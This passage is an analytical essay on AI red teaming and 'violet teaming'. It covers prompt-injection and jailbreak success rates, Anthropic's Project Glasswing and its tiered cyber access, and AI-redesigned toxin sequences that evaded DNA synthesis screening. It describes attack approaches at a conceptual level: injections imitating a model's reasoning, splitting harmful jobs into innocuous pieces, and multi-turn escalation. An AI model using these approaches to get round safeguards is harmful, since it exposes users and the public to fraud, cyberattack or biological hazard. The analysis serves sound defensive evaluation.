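Two of OpenAI's most favourable results concern what it calls direct prompt injection. In these attacks, the user tries to override instructions from the company that built the product through their own message, rather than through text hidden in an email or web page. OpenAI says that on its hardest test of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. It also says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

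The first result is a ratio, and OpenAI's announcement gives neither the two rates nor the name of the earlier model. A sixfold drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would matter very differently to a customer. The second result is a rate, but the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts.

OpenAI's other results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the attack.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | How often they succeeded |
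|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest, replayed | Never, after a person corrected one wrongly graded case |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios, with the chance to practise | Under 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | About 4%, down from about 95% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |

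The perfect result in the first row is the least informative, because real attackers don't limit themselves to last year's attacks. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. The third row shows a similar effect on a small scale, as a new attacker sometimes succeeded in the same kind of scenario.

The last row is the hardest test of whether the repair works on attacks that GPT-5.6 didn't train on. OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one collection of tasks from each area and the whole area of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted most of these attacks, so it had learned something general, but it was far from secure against them. Some of the failures were due to grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes stop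 any model from reaching a perfect score.

A model can also look more robust because it refuses more requests. OpenAI says it checked for this and found GPT-5.6's normal abilities unaffected. OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defender, chose the tests and reported the results. Outsiders would struggle to verify any of these results, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it.

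### What a very low failure rate means

Suppose the maker of the email assistant runs 1,000 attacks and none of them succeeds. If the attacks are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)^1000. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and lower when *p* is higher. So, at the usual 95% level of confidence, the test can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%, but not lower ones.

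If every attack fails, dividing three by the number of attacks gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05%, the company would need about 6,000 attacks without a success.

Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 0.05%, the figure OpenAI reports for GPT-Red's direct injections. The chance that 1,000 independent attacks all fail is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, so the attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 5,000 attacks, that chance rises to about 92%. A success rate this low may therefore give little protection against someone who can automate the attacks and needs only one to succeed.

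Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts don't influence each other, and that the test attacks resemble those the model will face, but real attackers violate all three assumptions.

An average success rate of 0.05% could mean that every attack has the same small chance of working, or that one kind of attack in 2,000 always works and the others never do. In the second case, attackers succeed only if they find that kind of attack, and then they succeed every time. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that real models are closer to this uneven pattern, since its average rate was low but attacks worked in some scenarios and not at all in others.

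Earlier attempts also affect later ones. Wallace and colleagues' test of repeated tries showed that attackers learn from failure. Attackers also reuse what works, which makes a second success much easier than the first. In the 2025 contest, one contestant's template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. A thousand rewordings of one weak attack may be little more likely to succeed than a single attempt, and the developer may notice them and block the account. But rewordings also make a developer's own test less informative. If none of its 1,000 attacks succeeded but all were rewordings of a few basic ones, the true failure rate could be well above 0.3% for a different kind of attack.

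The last assumption is the hardest to check. OpenAI's 0.05% comes from attacks by GPT-Red on a model that had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A person with another approach might do much better, or worse because they know less about the system. The 39% is therefore useful for judging the size of the risk, but not as a forecast.

### Comparisons across developers

Testing companies have published results for several developers' models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its prompt-injection contest several times in 2026, and Reflection and other leading developers are co-sponsoring a related prize competition.

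Gray Swan also ran a contest called Hazard Hunt from 16 to 27 November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results that the company updated on 2 December, lists 24 models for it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. The tracker also gives totals that appear to cover the same contest, although they count 26 models. In these totals, 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308, or 2.8%, succeeded. Only 1,179 of the testers, about one in four, had any success, so the result of such a contest depends heavily on how many skilled people take part.

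If the testers had spread their attempts evenly over 26 models, each model would have faced about 219,000 attempts, and even a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 600 successful attacks. With a sample this large, the differences between the best and worst models are much too big to be due to chance, although testers may have put more effort or skill into attacking some models than others.

The overall success rate has stayed close to 3% from one contest to the next. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes an earlier and larger contest than the one OpenAI copied. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 AI agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. These rates show that skilled people keep finding ways in when a contest gives them new targets. Models may still have improved, but the rates come from different tests, because Gray Swan brings in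 new models and scenarios and attackers learn from earlier rounds.

Gray Swan's own benchmarks, which it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them, also show differences between models. One measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In reports from November 2026, this chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it was 2.9% for Astra and 6.2% for Neon.

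Scale AI, which also tests models for developers, found a wider gap in its work on cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that in September the company gave 1,849 human-written prompts to six unnamed models. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model that anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. All the leading closed models stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

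These percentages come from single prompts with no follow-up. Oathout and colleagues recommend harder tests, in which the model works as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and graders judge the whole conversation. Attackers often split a job into harmless-looking pieces, so a model could do well on the 1,849 prompts and still give an attacker a working tool over ten messages.

Anthropic made a similar criticism of the field in a paper of 13 November 2026. According to Business Standard, it argued that testing with single prompts and counting refusals can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a partner, and no single question looks alarming. Anthropic also warned about using language models as judges, since they can miss harmful information, score longer answers higher,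 or rate a reply as safe because it includes a warning. Gray Swan's 2025 contest and Scale's test both relied partly or wholly on such judges.

Scale and Gray Swan both sell testing. Scale says it does this work for leading AI developers, businesses and public bodies, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers results they can cite when they release a model. Evidence that models fail is good advertising for both firms, but they also have reasons not to embarrass their clients. Gray Swan names every model, which makes its results easier to challenge than Scale's. It would still be better if an organization with nothing to sell repeated the comparisons.

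### From attack success to harm

The total harm from prompt injection depends on how many attacks people attempt, what share of them succeed, and how much each success harms the victim. These experiments measure only the share that succeed, and only on tasks the organisers chose.

Suppose email assistants read ten million messages a day and one message in 100,000 contains an attack. At a success rate of 0.5%, one of those 100 daily attacks would succeed every two days. The harm could range from a lost dinner reservation to leaked merger terms. If better tools then made attacks ten times as common while developers halved the success rate, five times as many attacks would succeed, even though every published test would show an improvement.

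A lower rate may also prevent more harm from prompt injection than from misuse. An attacker who wants a law firm's files has to get past the assistant that the firm uses, so repairing that assistant protects the firm directly. But someone who wants help writing malicious software can choose any model. Oathout and colleagues point out that attackers refused by one model will turn to a more permissive one, and in their test an open-weight model answered 44% of the prompts. Reducing violations from 16% to 1% in a closed model may therefore prevent few cyberattacks if a more permissive model is just as capable.

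Finally, these experiments can find only failures that somebody thought to define. GPT-Red is good at discovering methods of attack. OpenAI credits an early version with finding a new class of attack, the one that imitates a model's own reasoning. Contestants had also used this approach in late 2025, however, when it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. But people give GPT-Red its goals, and it earns a reward only if a program or another model can detect that it has reached them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

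Gemini's pictures of German soldiers were a failure of this unplanned kind. No attacker was involved, and a test that counted successful jailbreaks would have missed them. An automated red team could have produced thousands of such pictures, but only after someone had specified that they counted as failures.

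## Violet teaming in software security: the record of Project Glasswing

The fullest example of violet teaming so far comes from software security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and, in what it called Project Glasswing, gave it to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their flaws before attackers had a model as capable. Anthropic doesn't use Ovadya's term "violet teaming" in its announcements, and its critics don't seem to use it either, so applying the term to the project is an interpretation.

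Glasswing has also produced a public count of how many flaws people found, checked and fixed, which developers' accounts of red teaming mostly lack. Anthropic reports 129,000 verified flaws and a prominent critic reports 217 fixes, but these figures cover different software, so they are easy to misread.

### From a test result to a restricted release

In the weeks before it announced Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws unknown to its developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of them without human steering. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in the video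 software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The developers who maintain the software had already patched the flaws in these three examples when Anthropic described them.

On 7 April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because it first needed better safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

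In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and thought those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

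Anthropic then loosened the restrictions. By August, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that refuses cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme, in which vetted security teams had been using Anthropic's less capable models with fewer blocks (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Applicants to the merged programme now enter one of three tiers.

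| Tier | Who can join | What members may do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigate incidents, analyse malicious software, and find and confirm flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | All of that, plus simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A small group that Anthropic vets together with the US government, including the existing Glasswing members | Test systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |

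Anthropic tested the tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense safeguards blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* adds that the model does equally well with no safeguards. The Red Team tier still blocks a few extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise its safety depends mostly on whether Anthropic admits the right organisations and notices misuse afterwards.

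### How Glasswing does on the three tests

Anthropic identified the world's most critical software as the public good at risk and explained how its own model could endanger it. The clearest example of violet teaming in Project Glasswing is Anthropic's scanning of open-source software, which anyone may use and change and which volunteers often maintain. When a partner repairs its internal systems, more of the benefit stays with that company, although its customers gain too.

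The defence also used the system that created the danger. Finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and repairing it, so a model that is dangerous to software is almost certain to be useful for defending it. But the model can help one side more than the other, because after finding a flaw, an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get users to install it.

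Glasswing also passes the test of timing, since the partners had the model while the public did not. The value of this head start depends on whether attackers could have found the same flaws with other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026), cites evidence that it does. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. If Schneier is right, the partners still got free use of a good tool, but their lead over attackers was smaller than Anthropic suggested.

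The progress report also mentions a case close to Ovadya's idea of a warning system for scams. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. This is a single example, and Anthropic doesn't explain what the model contributed.

OpenAI has restricted access in a similar way. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with ChatGPT subscribers due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it would widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme named Daybreak. This arrangement is closer to Anthropic's October tiers than to the original Glasswing, because the public got a restricted version of the model almost at once. Whether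 Daybreak amounts to violet teaming depends on what its members use Astra to defend.

### What became of the flaws in open-source software

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had triaged 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of high or critical severity. The model had therefore overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws in the triaged group.

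From these rates, Anthropic projected that all 6,202 reports would include nearly 3,900 flaws of high or critical severity. This assumes the 4,450 unchecked reports resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number would be lower.

Once reviewers have confirmed a flaw, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. By late May, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, or about 14%. The 530 include 175 that the model had rated high or critical without a human check, so not all of them are among the 1,094. These 175 came from 1,129 unchecked reports that Anthropic had sent to maintainers who asked not to wait for review. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting for disclosure.

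Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. By convention, finders give maintainers 90 days before making a flaw public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably undercounted the fixes. Finally, maintainers were overloaded, since they were already receiving many poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The high- and critical-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average.

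Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to etn.se's *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, 180 were high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox flaws altogether, compared with a record of 31 the year before.

Mozilla develops Firefox itself, so it didn't have to persuade outside developers to read the reports, and it decides when to release a new version. Business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's paid scanning product, also made repairs quickly, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's explanation is similar, that these companies were mostly repairing their own code. This suggests that the number of repairs depends heavily on whether the organisation receiving the reports has staff to act on them.

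### The October survey and the November ledger

Anthropic published much larger figures in October. CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own open-source scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were high or critical in severity. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because only some partners had answered its survey.

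Punto Informatico reports that the data came from 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 flaws were patched. Anthropic had admitted about 200 partners to the project by then. If the others had found as many flaws on average as those 33, the total would be about six times higher, which may be how Anthropic arrived at its claim. But partners that had found many flaws may have been more willing to answer, which would make that estimate too high. Todd reports that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so the real number of patches is probably higher than 9,300, but nobody outside Anthropic and its partners can say by how much.

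The critics rely mainly on a different source, Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes only a fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the confidential report. If the report were later changed, the fingerprint would no longer match. Anthropic can therefore keep a flaw secret while maintainers fix it and still prove afterwards that the report existed. In June Schneier had complained that Anthropic withheld the details and "just says 'trust us'". The fingerprints partly address this complaint, although they can't show that a report is correct.

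Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has analysed the ledger several times. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had listed 7,349 in the ledger and marked 217 as fixed. Garrity called this "a staggering failure". Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic had withdrawn 419 of the 7,349 entries and marked 1,654 as duplicates. Of the remaining 5,276, it had not yet reported 193 to maintainers. The share of flaws fixed depends on which of these totals is used.

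| Total | Number | Share marked fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the model suspected | 37,966 | 0.57% |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 | 3.0% |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals | 5,276 | 4.1% |
| Remaining entries that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,083 | 4.3% |

The 0.57% is calculated correctly, but it is a poor measure of how often people fix real flaws. In its dashboard notes, Anthropic (2026) defines the candidates in the first row as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" the model produced, before any triage. Nobody has checked most of them, and maintainers can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The 4.3% in the last row is still low, but it is a fairer measure of what happens after a report arrives.

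Even 217 is probably too low, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of security flaws) to Anthropic's work. A CVE doesn't prove that a patch exists, but maintainers often publish the two together. The total for all of Glasswing must also be higher than 217, because Mozilla fixed more flaws than that in a single version of Firefox. The ledger covers Anthropic's scanning of open-source projects, while the 129,000 flaws come mostly from partners examining their own systems, so dividing a number from one by a number from the other doesn't give a repair rate.

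Garrity also seems to have misunderstood the duplicates in the ledger, which Anthropic says are findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own. He took their rise, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Under Anthropic's definition, the rise suggests poor sorting by Anthropic more than lost time. Garrity also found it suspicious that Anthropic could claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were real while duplicates accumulated. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that the maintainers have decided not to fix. The number of separate flaws worth fixing could therefore be much lower than the 94.2% suggests.

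The change over time is better evidence for his case. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. It updates the ledger in occasional batches, so some fixes may be missing. More than half of the entries were new since September, and the 90 days may not have run out for many of them. But they had run out for flaws that maintainers had known about since May. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's questions when his article appeared.

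VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. This conclusion is weaker, because a low number would be normal even if the findings were valuable. Todd reports that attackers have exploited about 1% of all AI-discovered flaws, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. A flaw may also go unexploited because someone patched it in time. Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, told Todd that a flaw can be worth fixing before anyone exploits it, but that a large count doesn't prove that the findings are valuable.

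VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the argument, because it helps customers decide which flaws to repair first, and that service looks more useful if most discoveries hardly matter. Its counts are still easy to verify against the public ledger. Readers cannot check the partner survey in the same way, and Anthropic has at least as much reason to present the results favourably.

### What the reports looked like to curl

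Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source tool for transferring data with more than 20 billion installations. He has several times published his team's assessments of Anthropic's findings, which show in some detail what triage involves for the people who receive the reports.

In May someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code for Stenberg. The report listed five "confirmed" flaws. According to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Three were limitations that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug that didn't affect security. The report also listed about 20 other bugs. Stenberg said these were well explained and included almost no false alarms.

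Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing, because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. His team had already used several AI tools to fix 200 to 300 bugs over the previous eight to ten months, so there may have been little left to find. He told etn.se that he couldn't explain why Mythos had found 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl. Firefox is much larger, and Mozilla may have run many more scans. Stenberg still thought that modern AI models are much better at this work than traditional code analysers, and that projects which don't use AI leave flaws for attackers to find.

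By late August, Mythos was reporting no further flaws in curl. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) says that his company's system then found six within days. AISLE competes with Anthropic and was advertising its product.

Anthropic changed its approach in October, when it had more than 29,000 suspected flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers request free scans and sends them the model's reports without human review. curl joined at the end of the month. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that an automated email on 5 November disclosed 45 flaws and 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic rated one of the 45 flaws as medium severity and the rest as low. Each report included a way to reproduce the problem, and many included a suggested patch. Stenberg pointed out that curl had asked for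 this, and that someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same problems.

By 9 November, curl's team had rejected 19 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck could see, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided. About three-quarters of the reports the team had ruled on were therefore not security flaws. Garrity considers this a reason to doubt Anthropic's claimed accuracy.

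Anthropic's own trial of the scanner went much better. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers assessed 97 findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 good enough to disclose, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid. Both results could be right, because the trial covered only findings that were supposed to be of high or critical severity, while almost all of curl's were of low severity. Curl has also had more scrutiny than most software. The model may also report a crash as a security flaw when the maintainer considers it a harmless bug because it needs an unlikely combination of settings. Anthropic warns that the scanner can overstate severity or misunderstand what a project is meant to protect against.

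Other maintainers have been more positive. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software protects much internet traffic, told Help Net Security that AI-generated reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier. He said Anthropic's were as good as those written by people, and sometimes better. He especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, since an engineer can verify those right away.

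### Who paid, and who gained

Anthropic paid for much of the searching. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits. If Anthropic normally charges more for the model than it spends on running it, the credits cost the company less than their face value, so its real expense was probably well below $139 million.

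Anthropic also had something to gain. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Many of the partners were large companies of the kind that buy such models, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. By August, customers could run Mythos 5 in Claude Security and pay for it as part of their normal usage. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* points out that Anthropic relies heavily on open-source code, so it benefits when someone secures that code.

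Glasswing's security work is still useful, but it is limited evidence about Ovadya's claim that developers have few incentives for violet teaming. In software security, many of the organisations that an attack would harm are also customers who will pay for the defence, unlike most people who receive scam emails.

The partners gained early access and, for a time, free use of a model that their competitors couldn't get. Ordinary users of Firefox or Linux gained safer software and paid nothing. The open-source maintainers received the reports, but also much of the remaining work. If checking one report takes two hours, one person working full-time would need about five years to check the 4,866 reports in the ledger that maintainers had received but not fixed, not including time to write patches.

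More Claude credits can only partly relieve the shortage Anthropic describes, which is of people with time to review Claude's output. Anthropic has said since June that it wants to move its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and many partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. The August fund's grants consist of Claude credits, which are meant to pay for patching as well as scanning. But Stenberg has found that patches from AI tools are often incomplete, so a developer still has to test and adjust them.

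OSS Scanner moves the first round of checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the programme, and unchecked findings have no 90-day deadline. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time to investigate more. This protects small projects from receiving more reports than they can handle, but a widely used library maintained by one exhausted volunteer may get the least help.

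## Violet teaming in biology and public information

Titus and Russell wrote about violet teaming with biotechnology in mind, while Ovadya was mainly worried about public information and the institutions that rely on it. Neither field has a record of violet teaming on the scale of Project Glasswing, but in at least one case in biology, researchers used AI to find a weakness in a shared defence and then helped to fix it.

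### Checking a design while the model writes it

Proteins carry out most functions in living cells. They are chains of units called amino acids, whose order largely determines what shape the chain folds into and what the protein does. Researchers use AI models to design new proteins for vaccines and drugs, and someone could use the same models to redesign a toxin.

Titus and Russell proposed building the defence into the model. Software would check each DNA or protein sequence for risk factors such as virulence and transmissibility as the model generated it, to catch hazardous designs before they were complete. They wanted researchers to measure whether the restricted model was still good at ordinary protein engineering and whether it was less useful for causing harm than an unrestricted one. They did not build such a system or report any results.

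Many biological design tools are open source, so a user who runs their own copy could remove the check. It is also hard to decide what counts as hazardous. Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, said on a Microsoft Research podcast that a person can tell by looking at a generated image whether a model should produce it, but cannot do this with a protein. He wants most safeguards to be in the wider system around the models.

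Few developers of biological models seem to have adopted any safeguards. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026) cites a database of 1,196 such models, kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which only 3.2% (about 38) had documented safeguards. Others may have undocumented safeguards, but the figure suggests that Titus and Russell's idea has had little effect on common practice.

Even a working version would not clearly be violet teaming in Ovadya's sense, because it restricts the model instead of giving an outside institution a defence. Titus came closer to Ovadya's meaning in a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus* (Titus, 2023). He mostly uses "violet teaming" to mean asking economists, ethicists, doctors and others to help assess risks, but he adds that a key aspect is using "the very technology of concern" for solutions.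 He suggests that AI and automated laboratories could help people respond quickly to a new biological threat.

### Rewriting toxins to test the DNA companies

A design for a hazardous protein can't hurt anyone until someone makes the protein. To make one, a laboratory usually orders DNA that encodes it from a synthesis company. Many of these companies screen both the customer and the sequence. Their software has mostly looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it might miss a redesigned toxin with a very different sequence.

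In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and asked Wittmann to test this. They used open-source AI tools to write thousands of new sequences for the potent poison ricin, meant to fold into the same shape as the original. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the method to paraphrasing a sentence, where the words change but the meaning stays the same. Two large DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening software, which failed to flag them.

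Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. A patch for ricin might not work for anything else, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, most of them under export controls, and 10 viral proteins. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated about 76,000 variants. The team then compared how four screening tools performed before and after their makers updated them.

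The researchers used software to predict the shape of each variant, without making any of the proteins. They scored how closely the predicted shape matched the original and how reliable the prediction was. The variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work as toxins, so the team most wanted the tools to catch those. A tool that also flagged every variant that wouldn't work would give DNA companies more orders to investigate without making anyone much safer.

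Science published the results in October 2025. Before the patches, one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins, according to a news story carried by Event Frontier. After the patches, the tools missed about 3% of variants, according to Science News.

The first percentage is for the worst tool and the second seems to describe the patched tools together, so they are not a proper before-and-after comparison. The 3% probably also leaves out many of the 76,000 variants. Schneier (2025), in *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, includes an account that all four tools generally did not flag a cluster of variants that were unlikely to fold correctly. Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, claims a large improvement only for the variants more likely to keep their function. So the patches worked well on the designs that mattered most, as far as a computer could identify them.

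### How long the patch will last

No one knows whether any of the missed variants would be poisonous. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins to test how well such redesigns work in practice. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) take the study's results as evidence that the tested design tools may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and gets past a patched screen. That is reassuring about those tools, but results from harmless proteins may not hold for toxins.

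Wittmann and colleagues also tested whether a buyer could avoid detection by ordering a redesigned gene in pieces. Two of the four tools worked well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers concluded that even a determined buyer would probably trigger a warning.

This test was easier than it may sound because the pieces came from variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught when they were whole. The result therefore does not cover the variants that most of the tools had missed. The researchers also reused variants from their original study instead of generating new ones with the latest design software. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist and took part in both studies, said in the podcast that he would like someone to repeat the exercise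 every six months, because the design tools in the first study were already two years old.

Better design tools could make the patched software useless if they can produce working proteins that hardly resemble any known protein. Schneier expects AI's ability to create something deadly to improve faster than its ability to detect the components. The researchers propose predicting what a protein does instead of comparing its sequence with a list. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that a model can learn, and recommends starting with toxins. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no such system was ready for use as of July 2026.

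NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes another approach, Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio. This proof of concept puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins, without degrading their function, to help DNA companies judge whether an order is safe. The design model would then be part of the screening system. But SynthID Bio can only mark the output of models whose developers adopt it, and someone with bad intentions could use a different model.

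### Deciding what to publish

The team treated its discovery like a serious software flaw and kept it secret while working on the patches. Around July 2024, they told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium where to get the improved software. The consortium is an industry group that has grown to more than 40 companies and organisations.

Publication took far longer than the repair. Wittmann recalled that the team wrote its first paper within a month, then spent 18 months to two years deciding what to publish. Some experts told them that nobody could build defences without the details, while others wanted them to share nothing. The Tech (2025) reports that Science rejected the first submission because the description was too vague to reproduce. This did not surprise Horvitz, since the team had kept it vague to stop criminals from reproducing the work.

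They published the findings but restricted the most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, reviews requests for three levels of access. The first covers the redesigned sequences, the second adds whether the screening tools caught them, and the third covers the computer code. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that most people with a recognisable institution and a reason to want the data should be able to get it, and that anyone refused is told why and can reply.

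This is a sensible compromise, although it depends on IBBIS judging people correctly for as long as the material is dangerous. It also made the work more persuasive. Alexanian found that people who had read several papers about AI and biological weapons were more convinced by this one because it contained data.

### How close it comes to violet teaming

The Paraphrase Project clearly passes the first test for violet teaming. The researchers identified how AI design tools could defeat the screening that stops people from buying dangerous DNA, which is the public good at risk.

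It is less clear whether the work passes the second test, that people build the defence with the same system. The software makers used examples from the design tools to improve and check their patches, so the work could not have been done without those tools. But the patched software still screens orders mainly by their sequences, and it does not need the design tools to do so. OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to label training data for its content filters raised a similar problem. Screening by predicted function would pass the test more easily if it used the same kind of protein model that makes the redesigns possible.

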